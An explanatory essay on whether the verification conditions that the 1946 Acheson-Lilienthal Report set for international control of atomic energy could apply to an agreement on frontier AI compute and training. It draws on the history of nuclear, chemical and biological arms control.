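# International verification of dual-use technologies: the conditions set for atomic energy in 1946 and whether frontier AI meets them

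## The control problem in 1945 and in AI today

A dual-use technology has both peaceful and dangerous uses, which share materials, equipment or knowledge. Nuclear energy is the standard example, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States can agree to allow only the peaceful uses, but each needs a way to know whether the others are keeping the agreement. Verification means collecting and judging evidence of whether they are. In 1946 American planners designed an early and unusually detailed scheme for verifying an agreement on atomic energy. Researchers and United Nations advisers now ask whether states could verify an agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and their development.

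Dual use makes verification hard because an inspector who finds an enrichment plant must still work out what it is for, whereas a stockpile of nerve gas shells is itself a violation. Harry Truman, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada, acknowledged in a joint statement in November 1945 that the military use of atomic energy depended largely on the same methods and processes as the industrial use (Truman Library, 1945).

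Sixty years later, a panel of government experts met the same obstacle. The panel's United Nations report, *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), defines verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. This definition excludes deciding what to prohibit and how to respond to a violation, which are separate problems. The panel also conceded that with dual-use items, inspectors may miss a violation, or may see the activity but be unable to confirm that it is illicit. Inspections must also allow states to keep legitimate military and commercial secrets.

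### How a bomb and a model are made

Making an atomic bomb begins with uranium ore, which refineries turn into metal or a chemical compound. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, with only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, whose nuclei split readily when a neutron strikes them. Each split (fission) releases energy and more neutrons, and in a large enough mass of concentrated material this chain reaction grows fast enough to explode. Such material can be made in two ways. An enrichment plant, like the wartime ones at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, raises the share of uranium-235 until it predominates. A reactor, like those at Hanford in Washington State, runs a slow chain reaction in which some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a chemical plant then extracts. Both products are fissile material, meaning they can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. The last step is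 to build a weapon around this material. Both methods need uranium, the only natural substance that can keep a chain reaction going. Thorium, a more abundant metal, can also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process.

Building a frontier model starts with AI chips, which are processors designed for the calculations that train and run large AI models. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures roughly 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The developer buys or rents many thousands of these chips, wired together in data centers. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which start out more or less random. The chips run text and other data through the model, compare its output with the right answer, and shift each weight slightly in the direction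 that would have reduced the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems or answering well. The product is a file of weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model to answer questions or write software, which is called inference. Copying the file costs almost nothing, whereas a state that wants a second bomb has to obtain more fissile material.

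Training and inference use the same kind of chip, and often the same chips, so it matters how one measures them. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures the computation that went into a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. By mid-2026 the largest known run was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, puts that run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and finds that the computation behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

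Chips differ so much in speed that capacity needs its own unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* converts other chips into this unit by comparing peak rates for 8-bit operations (a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic) and gives a world total of more than 15 million. The largest known data center, Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, accounts for roughly 700,000.

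An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 such operations a second, so the New Carlisle site can in principle perform about 1.4 × 10^21 a second. At that rate, it could do the computation used to train Grok 4 in about four days. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, and at a third of it the training would take a little under two weeks. A site that spends most of the year answering users' questions could therefore also complete a very large training run without additional chips.

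### From the Agreed Declaration to the weapons conventions

Truman, Attlee and King issued the Agreed Declaration on 15 November 1945, three months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They asked for a United Nations commission to propose safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". They also warned that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons. In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission with the mandate they had drafted.

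Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare the American position on international control of atomic energy. The committee took on five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority (a large public power company), three business executives, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks, and finished on 16 March 1946. The State Department published their text as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Its central proposal was an Atomic Development Authority, an international agency that would own and run all dangerous atomic activities.

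On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan along these lines to the UN commission. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the Authority and added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The commission endorsed his proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council, so the plan was not adopted, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts. The Department of Energy's *International Control* dates the plan's effective end to early 1947.

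The talks continued, but in June 1949 the commission's working committee resolved that further study would not be useful until the main powers had found some basis for agreement, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Northern Advocate's *Atomic Commission Suspends Activities* (1949) reported the suspension of meetings on 30 July. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) connects the end of the commission's work with the Soviet Union becoming a nuclear power that year, although the first Soviet test came after the suspension, at the end of August. The General Assembly formally dissolved the commission in 1952.

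The system that followed was more modest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote atomic energy and, in the words of its *History*, to "control" it. It owns no power reactors or enrichment plants. Its inspectors apply safeguards, which use accounting, inspection and surveillance to check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

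Biological and chemical technologies, which are also dual-use, have their own treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page of the UN disarmament office (UNODA). The convention has no inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997, has one, and UNODA describes its verification as stringent.

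### Frontier AI in December 2026

No binding international agreement limits frontier AI. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models. Chinese companies publish the best models whose weights anyone may download, and these are some months behind the American ones.

The companies that build AI models often do not own the chips they use. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. In 1945, by contrast, the bomb was a government project and only one country had it. States would sign an agreement on AI, but private firms would have to carry out most of it.

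Some proposals build on that arrangement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one that computer scientists are discussing. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the owner of the chips would check the notice before giving the developer access to them. The board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics.

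### The conditions set in 1946

Lilienthal's group first tried to design a good inspection system but gave up. They concluded unanimously that inspection could not provide security while each nation ran its own atomic industry, because the rivalry between those industries would put too much strain on inspectors. They still thought inspection vital, so they looked for the other conditions it needed to work. They found three, which can be tested elsewhere: control of an indispensable material, inspection simple enough to succeed, and an agency staffed by leading experts from what was then a small field.

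"Control" in the 1946 plan meant international ownership, which is very different from each state controlling what lies on its own territory and letting others check. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the Authority own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and operate the mines, refineries, plutonium-producing reactors and separation plants. Nations could do research, and in time run power reactors of a safer design, under licence and with material leased from the Authority.

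The Acheson-Lilienthal Report called its own system "reasonable and workable", but elsewhere offered the plan more cautiously, as "a place to begin". No government ever put it into effect, so there is no record of an Atomic Development Authority succeeding or failing. The evidence has to come from the regimes that followed, and it fits the question imperfectly. The IAEA inspects plants that remain in national hands, which is close to the arrangement the 1946 group expected to fail. The agency's history can show whether the group was too pessimistic about inspecting national programs, but it provides much less evidence about how well international ownership would have worked.

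The consultants thought themselves lucky that atomic energy required uranium, because rich deposits of it seemed to occur only under special geological conditions. If atomic energy could come from clay or iron, they wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, preventing its misuse would be vastly harder. They did not expect anyone to reproduce on earth, in the foreseeable future, the fusion of light nuclei that powers the sun, but the United States set off a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Controlling uranium still mattered, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to ignite it.

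For frontier AI, the chip is the candidate for the role that uranium ore played in plans for atomic control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that frontier models require computing power, which can be detected because it fills large data centers, can be counted and withheld, and is concentrated in few hands. Data and algorithms spread far more easily. Unlike ore, however, chips are made in factories, and a state that lacks chips can try to build factories.

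On the 1946 view, inspection can succeed when the activity itself is a violation. If only the international Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a danger signal, and inspectors don't need to establish what the miners intended. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also includes among its criteria that other nations should have time to act on a warning, and that a country which kept the agreement should still be relatively secure if the plan collapsed. Data centers fit this model badly because they are legal and useful almost everywhere. Unless an agreement banned large ones outright, inspectors would need to know what the chips inside were doing.

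The condition about experts came from a worry that inspectors would fall behind the people they were inspecting. Baruch wanted the Authority to be the world's leader in atomic knowledge so that it could recognise misuse. Neither he nor Lilienthal's group formally required the field to be small, but an agency can hope to hire a good share of the leading people, and to know roughly where the rest are working, only if it is. In 1946 most of the people who had built a bomb had worked on a single wartime project, whereas the people who build frontier models work for competing companies in rival countries.

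## Why the 1946 planners rejected inspection alone

When news of the bomb broke in August 1945, a common reaction was that nations should outlaw it and send inspectors to enforce the ban. Lilienthal's consultants started from the same idea and studied it in some detail before rejecting it. Their main reasons, given in the report the State Department published, had more to do with governments than with measuring instruments.

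The problem starts with dual use. If nations promise not to make bombs but keep their own atomic industries, a country may still run a plutonium-producing reactor for heat or power, and that reactor looks much the same as one in a bomb program. The difference is what the government intends to do with the plutonium, and other countries can only take its word for that.

Inspectors could look for evidence of whether countries were keeping their word. A technical committee of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb, advised the consultants on what this would require. Inspectors would have to cover every stage of every route from ore to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would need to understand each plant as well as its operators did and keep up with new discoveries, since they could not search intelligently for a factory that used a process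 they had never heard of. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to question staff of all ranks and keep track of where scientists worked, and the consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

The consultants thought rivalry between nations was an even bigger problem. Every government would want uranium and plants for its industry, which would also serve as a military reserve. Its neighbors would watch the reserve grow without knowing what it was for. That suspicion would give them a reason to start their own secret programs, even if they had signed the agreement in good faith. The consultants believed that the prohibition itself would encourage evasion, presumably because a secret bomb is most useful to a country whose rivals have none. Each inspection would also call the inspected state's honesty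 into question in front of its own citizens. The consultants concluded that no amount of technical skill could make up for these pressures, because better instruments and cleverer inspectors would not remove any of them.

The case against inspection alone rests partly on a judgment about how governments would behave. The consultants thought that competition for uranium would be far fiercer than competition for oil, since rich uranium deposits occur in fewer places and the material is critical for war. But they did not estimate how many evasions inspectors would miss. That number matters because a government may decide not to cheat even if it is far from certain to be caught.

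### The six criteria

Having given up on inspection as the main safeguard, the consultants wrote down what any adequate plan would have to do. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists six criteria:

1. The plan must reduce enforcement to a manageable size.
2. It must give clear and reliable danger signals, early enough for other nations to act, alone or together.
3. It must provide security if nations carry it out, and leave a country such as the United States relatively secure if it fails.
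4. It must do more than police. It should develop the peaceful uses of atomic energy and encourage research.
5. It must be able to cope with new dangers, so the agency that runs it has to be able to expand or contract.
6. It must involve international action and minimize rivalry between nations in the dangerous parts of the work.

If the argument about rivalry is right, inspection alone fails the last of these requirements almost by definition, because it leaves the rival industries in place. Although the list is about security, it calls for peaceful development because the consultants doubted that able scientists would join an agency that did nothing but police. The fallback requirement takes as its example the United States, the only country with the bomb in 1946. A government without one had less reason to find the requirement reassuring.

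### What an inspector must prove about a mine

The consultants proposed to solve this by changing what counted as a violation. Since every route to a bomb needed uranium, only the Atomic Development Authority would be allowed to mine it or turn it into fissile material. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* uses the example of a uranium mine to show how this would change an inspector's work.

Suppose first that nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes. Inspectors who find a mine then learn very little, because the mine is legal. To show a violation, they have to measure how much ore it yields, follow the ore through the refinery, find out which plants received the metal, and check what those plants did with it. If some of it is missing, they have to determine whether the cause is poor bookkeeping, theft or a bomb program. By then, work on turning the missing uranium into a weapon may be well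 advanced.

If only the Authority may mine uranium, inspectors have to show that a mine exists and that the Authority does not run it. Even if the owners wanted the uranium for a power station, the mine would be a violation, because in the consultants' words "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The warning also comes at the earliest step, while the violator still has to refine the ore, produce fissile material and build a weapon. Under the same rule, it would be a violation to start building a plutonium-producing reactor or an enrichment plant, or to interfere with one that belonged to the Authority.

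Ownership would give the Authority further advantages. Its geologists would survey the world's deposits and so learn where illegal mines were likely to be. It could design each plant with a layout and process that made diversion easy to spot, whereas an outside inspector would have to take the plant as the inspected state built it. It could also leave a deposit alone if the ore was too hard to audit.

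However, a rule that makes a violation easy to recognize does not help much in finding it. The consultants granted that camouflage or a remote site could hide a particular operation, but said the whole undertaking, from mine to bomb, should be impossible to hide because of its size. Elsewhere in the same text they were more careful, and would not claim that a vast effort could never be concealed.

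A drawback of the rule is that even nations that would never have built a bomb give up the right to mine their own uranium and run their own plants. In 1946 this would have disturbed few existing businesses, because uranium and thorium had little commercial use. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the early atomic negotiations can teach about technologies such as AI, contrasts the still unclear economic value of nuclear technology in the 1940s with AI's existing use around the world. A rule that only an international agency may operate a large data center would be as clear as the uranium rule, but it would mean taking over a working industry.

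### Safe and dangerous activities

The consultants did not want the Authority to own everything. They thought a complete monopoly would interfere with ordinary industry, breed suspicion and deceit, though less than inspection would, and in time lose public support. So they divided the field into dangerous and safe activities. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* defines an activity as dangerous if, as it stands or after subtle alterations, it solves one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing the fissile material, or making a weapon from it. An activity is safe if, with a little supervision, it physically cannot contribute to a bomb, whatever its operators intend.

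| Activity | Class | Consultants' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Provides the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | Produces fissile material |
| Running plutonium-producing reactors and extracting the plutonium | Dangerous | Produces fissile material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Helps turn the material into a weapon |
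| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Safe | No security reason to limit it |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | Too little material, and of the wrong quality |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe if supervised | Diversion would be slow and conspicuous |

Both kinds of reactor on the safe list depend on denaturing, which means making fissile material unfit for bombs by mixing in another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element behave alike in chemical reactions, so a chemical plant cannot separate them. A country that wanted the pure material back would need an isotope-separation plant like the one at Oak Ridge, though smaller. Uranium-238 denatures uranium-235, and isotopes such as plutonium-240 denature plutonium. Plutonium-240 emits neutrons spontaneously, and these can start the chain reaction before the bomb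 has fully compressed its core, so that it blows itself apart early and releases much less energy. The consultants believed that denatured material would still work in a reactor with no essential loss.

Power reactors were a borderline case. The consultants had in mind plants of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts that contained no ordinary uranium or thorium, which could turn into new fissile material. They suggested fixing iron or lead parts permanently in place so that nobody could replace them with uranium. A country that wanted bombs from such a plant would have to shut it down, clean the radioactive waste out of the fuel, remove the denaturant and set up weapons plants. The consultants thought this might take two or three years and yield a small number of bombs.

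However, only dangerous reactors could make the fuel for the safe ones. The consultants calculated that each kilowatt generated in a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt in a dangerous one. The Authority would run the dangerous reactors, so about half of the world's atomic power would remain an international monopoly.

The consultants did not expect the line between the two lists to stay fixed. They pointed out that new bomb designs might make denatured material usable, and that future enrichment plants might be smaller and use less power than those at Oak Ridge. In their view, an agency deserved confidence only if it was qualified to keep re-examining the line. The Authority would therefore do its own research on atomic explosives, which the plan denied to everyone else. The charter would name the clear cases and set up a procedure for the doubtful ones, with some decisions going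 to the Authority, some to a United Nations body and some to the member nations. The consultants also asked how the Authority could take back an activity already left to nations if a discovery showed it to be dangerous, but said only that they thought such problems manageable.

### The inspection that remained

The consultants called inspection a vital component of any system of safeguards, and their plan included a good deal of it. The only large-scale, systematic inspection would be for raw materials, much of it through geological surveys. The Authority's scientists would visit licensed research reactors as both inspectors and fellow researchers. Its engineers would frequently visit power reactors to give the operators technical advice and observe operations. Countries would have to accept these visits as a condition of leasing the fuel.

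The Authority would have no lease and no right to survey in some places. If it suspected a secret plant in one of them, it would take its evidence to an international body such as the International Court. If the judges found the evidence adequate, they could ask the government concerned to let the Authority in. The consultants offered this only as an idea worth exploring.

Two of the first readers, both on Acheson's committee, objected that the draft played inspection down too much. They were James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. Lilienthal agreed to make changes, but the final text remained largely critical of relying on inspection alone. Baruch later insisted on free access when he presented the American plan.

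### What happened to denaturing

The State Department released the report on 28 March 1946, and denaturing quickly became its most discussed idea. Time magazine called the passage on denaturing the report's "heart & soul" and reasoned that the plan's effectiveness depended on it. On 9 April, the State Department (1946) issued a clarification by twelve leading Manhattan Project scientists. Two of them, Oppenheimer and the chemist Charles Thomas, had helped write the report.

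The statement, reprinted with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, is more cautious. In March the consultants had written that no known method could make an effective explosive from denatured material unless someone first removed the denaturant. In April the scientists said that in some cases denaturing would only make a bomb much less effective. They estimated that a country would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or some months if it already had a plant. They thought it unwise to count on even a year's delay unless other countries could be reasonably sure that no such plant existed. They still expected denaturing to help, and noted that the report had never proposed to rely on it alone.

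Even this was too hopeful about plutonium. According to the lecture text *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (Nuclear Policy 101, 2021), several of the scientists who advised the consultants already knew of bomb designs that might overcome early ignition. One was a hollow core, which the designers of the first bombs had considered too risky to try. American tests in the late 1940s showed that such designs worked. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a large share of the supposed denaturants. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* calls the test successful and gives the yield only as less than 20 kilotons. Some critics have disputed whether the plutonium was reactor-grade, but the Department maintains that it was.

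Denaturing has worked better for uranium. Nobody can make a bomb from low-enriched uranium without enriching it further, so the protection lasts as long as a country has no enrichment plant, declared or secret. The consultants had specified power reactors that would produce no plutonium, but most of those that countries went on to build burn fuel that is mainly uranium-238 and produce plutonium as they run. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) lists nuclear power plants under the heading "on 2nd thought, not so safe" in its teaching slides.

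The failure of denaturing weakens the plan more than it weakens the case against inspection. The consultants used denaturing to decide how much they could leave in national hands. Their arguments that rivalry would defeat inspectors, and that an illegal mine is easier to judge than a legal one, did not rely on it. But if power reactors belong on the dangerous list, the Authority has to run those as well, and the plan moves toward the complete monopoly that the consultants thought nations would not accept. The Authority would also have had to face the question the consultants had left open, about taking an activity back from nations that had already invested in it.

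Other assumptions no longer hold either. Prospectors found uranium where nobody expected it in 1946, and later enrichment plants were much smaller than those at Oak Ridge and used far less power, which makes a secret program easier to hide.

Nuclear Policy 101 objects more broadly to the standard that the consultants expected inspection to meet. They believed that there was no adequate defense against atomic weapons and that a surprise attack could be devastating, so even one successful evasion would be intolerable. The economist Jacob Viner had already questioned the premise in November 1945. If a country can protect enough of its own weapons to strike back, an attacker gains much less by striking first. Inspection that catches most evasions might then be good enough. This objection has some force, but it assumes that the countries complying with the agreement still have bombs or can get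 them quickly, whereas the consultants were trying to design a world in which no nation had any.

### Whether later safeguards refute the argument

According to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, the 1946 consultants would not have trusted the Non-Proliferation Treaty even if every country had joined it and no country had nuclear weapons. The actual treaty is weaker, since it lets five members keep their weapons. It also leaves enrichment plants and reactors in national hands, so by the consultants' reasoning it should have worked badly.

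The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record gives some grounds for saying that the 1946 planners were wrong. They predicted that a ban enforced only by inspection would face, from the outset, conditions that "would destroy the system". Safeguards under the treaty have run for more than fifty years. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, says that national authorities cooperate with inspectors in the vast majority of cases. Germany and Japan both have enrichment plants and have not built bombs. Governments have tolerated foreign inspectors in their plants, and suspicion has not driven most of them into secret programs.

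Nuclear Policy 101 draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. The present rules allow a state to enrich uranium, separate plutonium and even hold weapon-ready material, and they rely on inspectors to notice if the state starts making bombs. A state with such material and a prepared device could put the two together within days or even hours, leaving other countries almost no time to respond. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it and tested a bomb. Governments have argued for years about what Iran's enrichment program was for, as one would expect when legality depends on purpose.

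Both readings overstate how far the world has relied on inspection alone. Most members of the treaty have never had an enrichment plant, and the main exporting countries restrict sales of the equipment for one. Many members that could have built bombs had an ally with nuclear weapons to protect them. In a country with no history of enrichment, the discovery of a secret plant would cause alarm whatever the government said it was for, which is close to what the consultants wanted. But unlike their plan, the treaty does not forbid enrichment, so a government can declare a plant and keep it.

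The record also doesn't include the case that worried the consultants most, in which great powers give up the bomb but keep the means to make it, and must trust inspectors to watch their rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union never tried this, and the treaty requires safeguards only of members without nuclear weapons. The breakdown of the 1946 talks doesn't settle whether the consultants were right either. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that mistrust and conflicting interests created several sufficient reasons for the talks to fail, whatever the merits of the plan.

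The consultants were therefore too pessimistic about inspecting national industries in general, but their doubts about inspection between great-power rivals remain largely untested. An agreement on frontier AI between the United States and China would depend on inspection between rivals, because each country would keep its own chips and developers and rely on inspectors to watch the other's.

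## Drawing the line between permitted and prohibited activity

Inspectors with enough access to detect cheating will usually see other things too, such as the layout of a base or the state of its defenses. The 1946 consultants worried about the resentment that inspections cause, but a government may also refuse inspections because it fears what a rival will learn. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this fear is the main obstacle to arms control.

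### How much inspectors can see

Their model has two states. One could try to arm itself in secret. The other can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own, all of which are expensive, so both would save something by making a deal. Under a deal, the first state decides in each round whether to cheat. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. A detected cheat loses its reward for complying, which can be no larger than S, the total that the deal saves the two sides. A successful cheat loses the reward as well, because the new weapon becomes public, but ends up better off by G than if it had simply been punished. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a deal can hold if

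[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is a cheat's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain. With the invented values S = 10, G = 50, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, the other state has to detect one failed attempt in three. If the weapon becomes easier to make, so that λ rises to 0.2 with the other values unchanged, the other state has to detect seven in eight.

Spies and satellites sometimes detect enough to deter a state from cheating on a deal. Otherwise that state has to let inspectors in, and the more they see, the better the other state would do in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point the other state gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal, so the inspected state will not grant that much access. A deal is possible only if the least access that would deter cheating is still safe to grant.

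The model implies that the two sides would always reach a deal if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. This assumes that enough access makes detection certain, which is reasonable for missiles but less so for AI models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that nobody yet knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model's weights.

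By 1996 Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded. American intelligence could not tell from outside whether the programs had stopped. Iraq had hidden most of its biological program for years, and outsiders learned of it only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. Inspectors therefore needed access to the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programs.

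Saddam also lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Almost all of the obstruction occurred at the palaces and the security office, and senior American officials took it as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

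Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The evidence about Iraq's motives is strong, but the conclusion also depends on whether the United States would have settled for disarmament. It was already backing coups, so it may have wanted more.

### Two properties of a technology

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed that two properties of a technology determine how severe the trade-off is. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. This depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low. The second property is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use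 the technology. When integration is high, inspectors checking one thing also learn about many others.

They then classified 24 weapon technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. They compared the result with the history of arms control.

| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Cases | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites | Agreements, with few problems of verification |
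| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, often limited in scope or with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Drones, cyber weapons, later satellites, modern biotechnology | Almost no agreements |

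Rockets are a useful test because the technology changed while the rivalry continued. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s new missiles were going into underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit the missiles.

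Space weapons became harder to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft over time. A 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit but had no provisions for verification, because American officials thought they could recognize a Soviet weapon there. In the 1970s spacecraft gained the ability to maneuver and dock, and a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, and at one stage Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of prohibited weapons.

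This evidence has some weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe graded each technology themselves, already knowing how the negotiations had turned out. Other explanations also fit the same events. In earlier work with Coe, Vaynman attributed the success of the missile talks to better spy satellites. The theory also predicts no agreements in the category that includes the Biological Weapons Convention, but Vaynman and Volpe count the convention in their favor because nobody can verify compliance with it. That is defensible, but treating exceptions this way makes the theory harder to refute.

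### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both define what they prohibit by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that use. The biological treaty has a similar rule for microbes and toxins. Inspectors cannot determine what to look for from either rule alone, and only the chemical treaty has further provisions that solve this problem.

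The Chemical Weapons Convention draws the line with three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, and a country may hold at most one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make inks and is one step away from mustard gas. A plant that handles more than one tonne of it a year must declare this, and inspectors may visit if it handles more than ten. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Plants must declare production above 30 tonnes a year and are open to inspection above 200. Inspectors can therefore check a plant's records and equipment against a number without having to judge its owners' intentions.

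In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, chemical weapons have a narrow military role, so inspectors at a dye factory learn little about a country's army. But they might learn a company's secrets, and the chemical industry successfully pressed for limits on what inspectors could see.

Lists of controlled chemicals can miss dangerous ones. The nerve agents known as Novichoks were not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules in 2018, when Russian operatives used one in Salisbury, England. Members added them the following year. Novichoks were already illegal under the convention's general definition of a chemical weapon, but no company had to declare the ingredients.

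The convention provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council can stop it. No member had requested one by the convention's 2023 review conference. Syria's record suggests that the threat of an inspection isn't enough to deter cheating. Syria joined in 2013, and the convention's own investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018. Other members strongly suspected Syria but still didn't request a challenge inspection, perhaps because they feared that inspectors would arrive too late and find nothing, which would have helped Syria.

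Biology has no useful equivalent of the tonnage thresholds in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, because a few vials of a microbe can grow into a dangerous quantity within weeks, in the same kind of fermenters that make vaccines. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterward greatly expanded its weapons program, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug maker. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected a violation but could not prove it, and they learned the scale of the program only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

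Members then spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, routine visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefense work and company secrets. These objections match the model closely, since the proposed visits were too weak to deter cheating but already too revealing for the United States to accept. The Bush administration was also skeptical of arms control treaties in general, so the technology may not fully explain the rejection.

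### Where frontier AI falls

Frontier AI resembles biology in that permitted and prohibited work may differ only in purpose. The same data center can train a model for drug research or for cyberattacks, and switching between them requires only new software and perhaps an afternoon. Companies and armed forces are adopting AI for so many tasks that inspectors with access to the models might learn about almost anything those organizations do. Vaynman and Volpe expect both problems to defeat attempts to control military AI. They suggest that governments agree to limit how they use AI rather than what AI they possess, although other countries could then respond to a violation only after the harm was done.

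However, their forecast goes beyond their evidence. They studied weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and deliberately excluded components such as microprocessors and the means of producing weapons. An agreement on frontier AI would probably regulate chips and training, which fall into the excluded categories.

An agreement could also draw its line at something other than military use. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman consider whether the great powers could have rescued the failed interwar talks on land forces by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked such a ban easily, but it would have cost the economy far too much. The 1946 rule on uranium mines applied the same principle at a much lower cost.

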